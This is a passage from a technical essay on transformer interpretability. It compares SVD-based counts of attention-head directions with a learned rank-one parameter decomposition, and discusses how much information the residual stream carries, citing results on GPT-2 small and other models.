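All these counts use singular directions as the unit, and the SVD forces those to be orthogonal. A model's features don't have to be. Suppose a head matches feature $f_1 = (1, 0)$ in the query with $g_1$ in the key, and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with $g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are at right angles and have length 1. Its QK matrix is

$$f_1^T g_1 + f_2^T g_2$$

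The SVD gives the query-side directions $(0.89, 0.45)$, which is halfway between the two features, and $(0.45, -0.89)$, which runs along their difference. A token that contains only $f_1$ has components of 0.89 and 0.45 along them, so a single feature looks like a two-dimensional signal.

The number of singular directions can also understate the number of features, since three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane take up only two directions. The count is therefore a reasonable measure of how much space a signal occupies, but not of how many distinct features it can carry.

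*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) presents a method that learns the parts of a weight matrix through training instead of calculating them. Like the SVD, it writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, plus a small remainder, but the parts needn't be orthogonal and can outnumber the matrix's dimensions. They are trained so that the model needs as few as possible on any given input, and so that removing any combination of the others largely preserves its output. To enforce this, training includes removals chosen to do damage. In the example above, such a method could give $f_1$ and $f_2$ a part each.

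They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and a 768-dimensional residual stream. The model used about 10,000 parts overall and needed an average of 205 at each token position. The second layer, which they studied most closely, uses only 15 query parts and 48 key parts, but 226 value parts and 97 output parts. Its six heads could have used up to 768 query directions. This supports the idea that deciding where to attend takes few directions and moving the content takes more, at least in one layer of a small model.

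The parts usually span several heads. One pair, a query part and a key part, directs attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's heads, and removing the query part greatly reduces that attention in every head that had it. A single pair can do this because the model uses rotary encoding, which makes the match depend on distance. If GPT-2 small works similarly, heads 8.6 and 8.10, which are in the same layer, might share one inhibition mechanism instead of having two separate channels, which an SVD of one head at a time could not reveal.

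Learned parts aren't perfect units either. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that one part was doing two unrelated jobs, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Running the model on only the parts it supposedly needs also raises its loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, so the missing parts must do something. The original model reached that level of loss after about a tenth of its training.

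They also measured how much the heads in that layer overlap in what they read and write through their OV matrices, giving more weight to directions along which real activations vary. For the heads involved in attending to the previous token, the subspaces they read from overlap about as much as random ones or slightly less, while the subspaces they write to overlap about as much as random ones or slightly more. The differences are small, but they suggest that these heads mostly carry different information from the same token.

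This comparison is between heads in the same layer, which can't send each other signals. It doesn't show how well a sender's output lines up with what a later receiver reads, so it isn't evidence for or against the inhibition channel. A direct test would be to learn parts for layers 7 to 9 of GPT-2 small and check whether one part writes along the output direction of 8.6.2. If several non-orthogonal parts shared that direction instead, the channel would still be narrow, but it would carry more than one kind of message.

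### The residual stream as a whole

Most of this evidence suggests that the residual stream as a whole carries a lot of information, and none of it establishes the opposite. Wang argues that the stream has room for millions of nearly separate channels, because a high-dimensional space has far more nearly orthogonal directions than dimensions. This argument is about capacity and doesn't show how many channels are in use. But across the seven models that Wang mapped, 70% to 89% of head pairs align much more or much less than chance would predict, which is hard to explain if only a few connections matter. Bushnaq and colleagues' model uses 205 parts at each position, which also suggests that a lot happens at once.

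Wang found that deleting a two-dimensional subspace from the stream destroyed 82% to 96% of the ability to continue repeated patterns in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. This shows that the subspace is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. To continue a pattern, a model needs information about which of tens of thousands of tokens came next last time, and two numbers seem unlikely to hold that reliably. The subspace may carry something that all the heads involved depend on, while other dimensions carry the token's identity. Wang also cites Tang and colleagues (2026), who found that a subspace of roughly 70 dimensions in Llama-3-8B carried most of the effect of task information from the prompt.

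Removing ACC++ signals leaves the stream vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the original, so these signals make up only a small share of it. The rest of the stream could still carry information that other heads or the MLPs use, or that contributes directly to the prediction.

One could test the broad claim by restricting the residual stream to a fixed subspace of perhaps 50 or 200 dimensions at every layer and measuring how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. Testing on IOI alone wouldn't be enough, because choosing between two names requires very little of what the model has learned.
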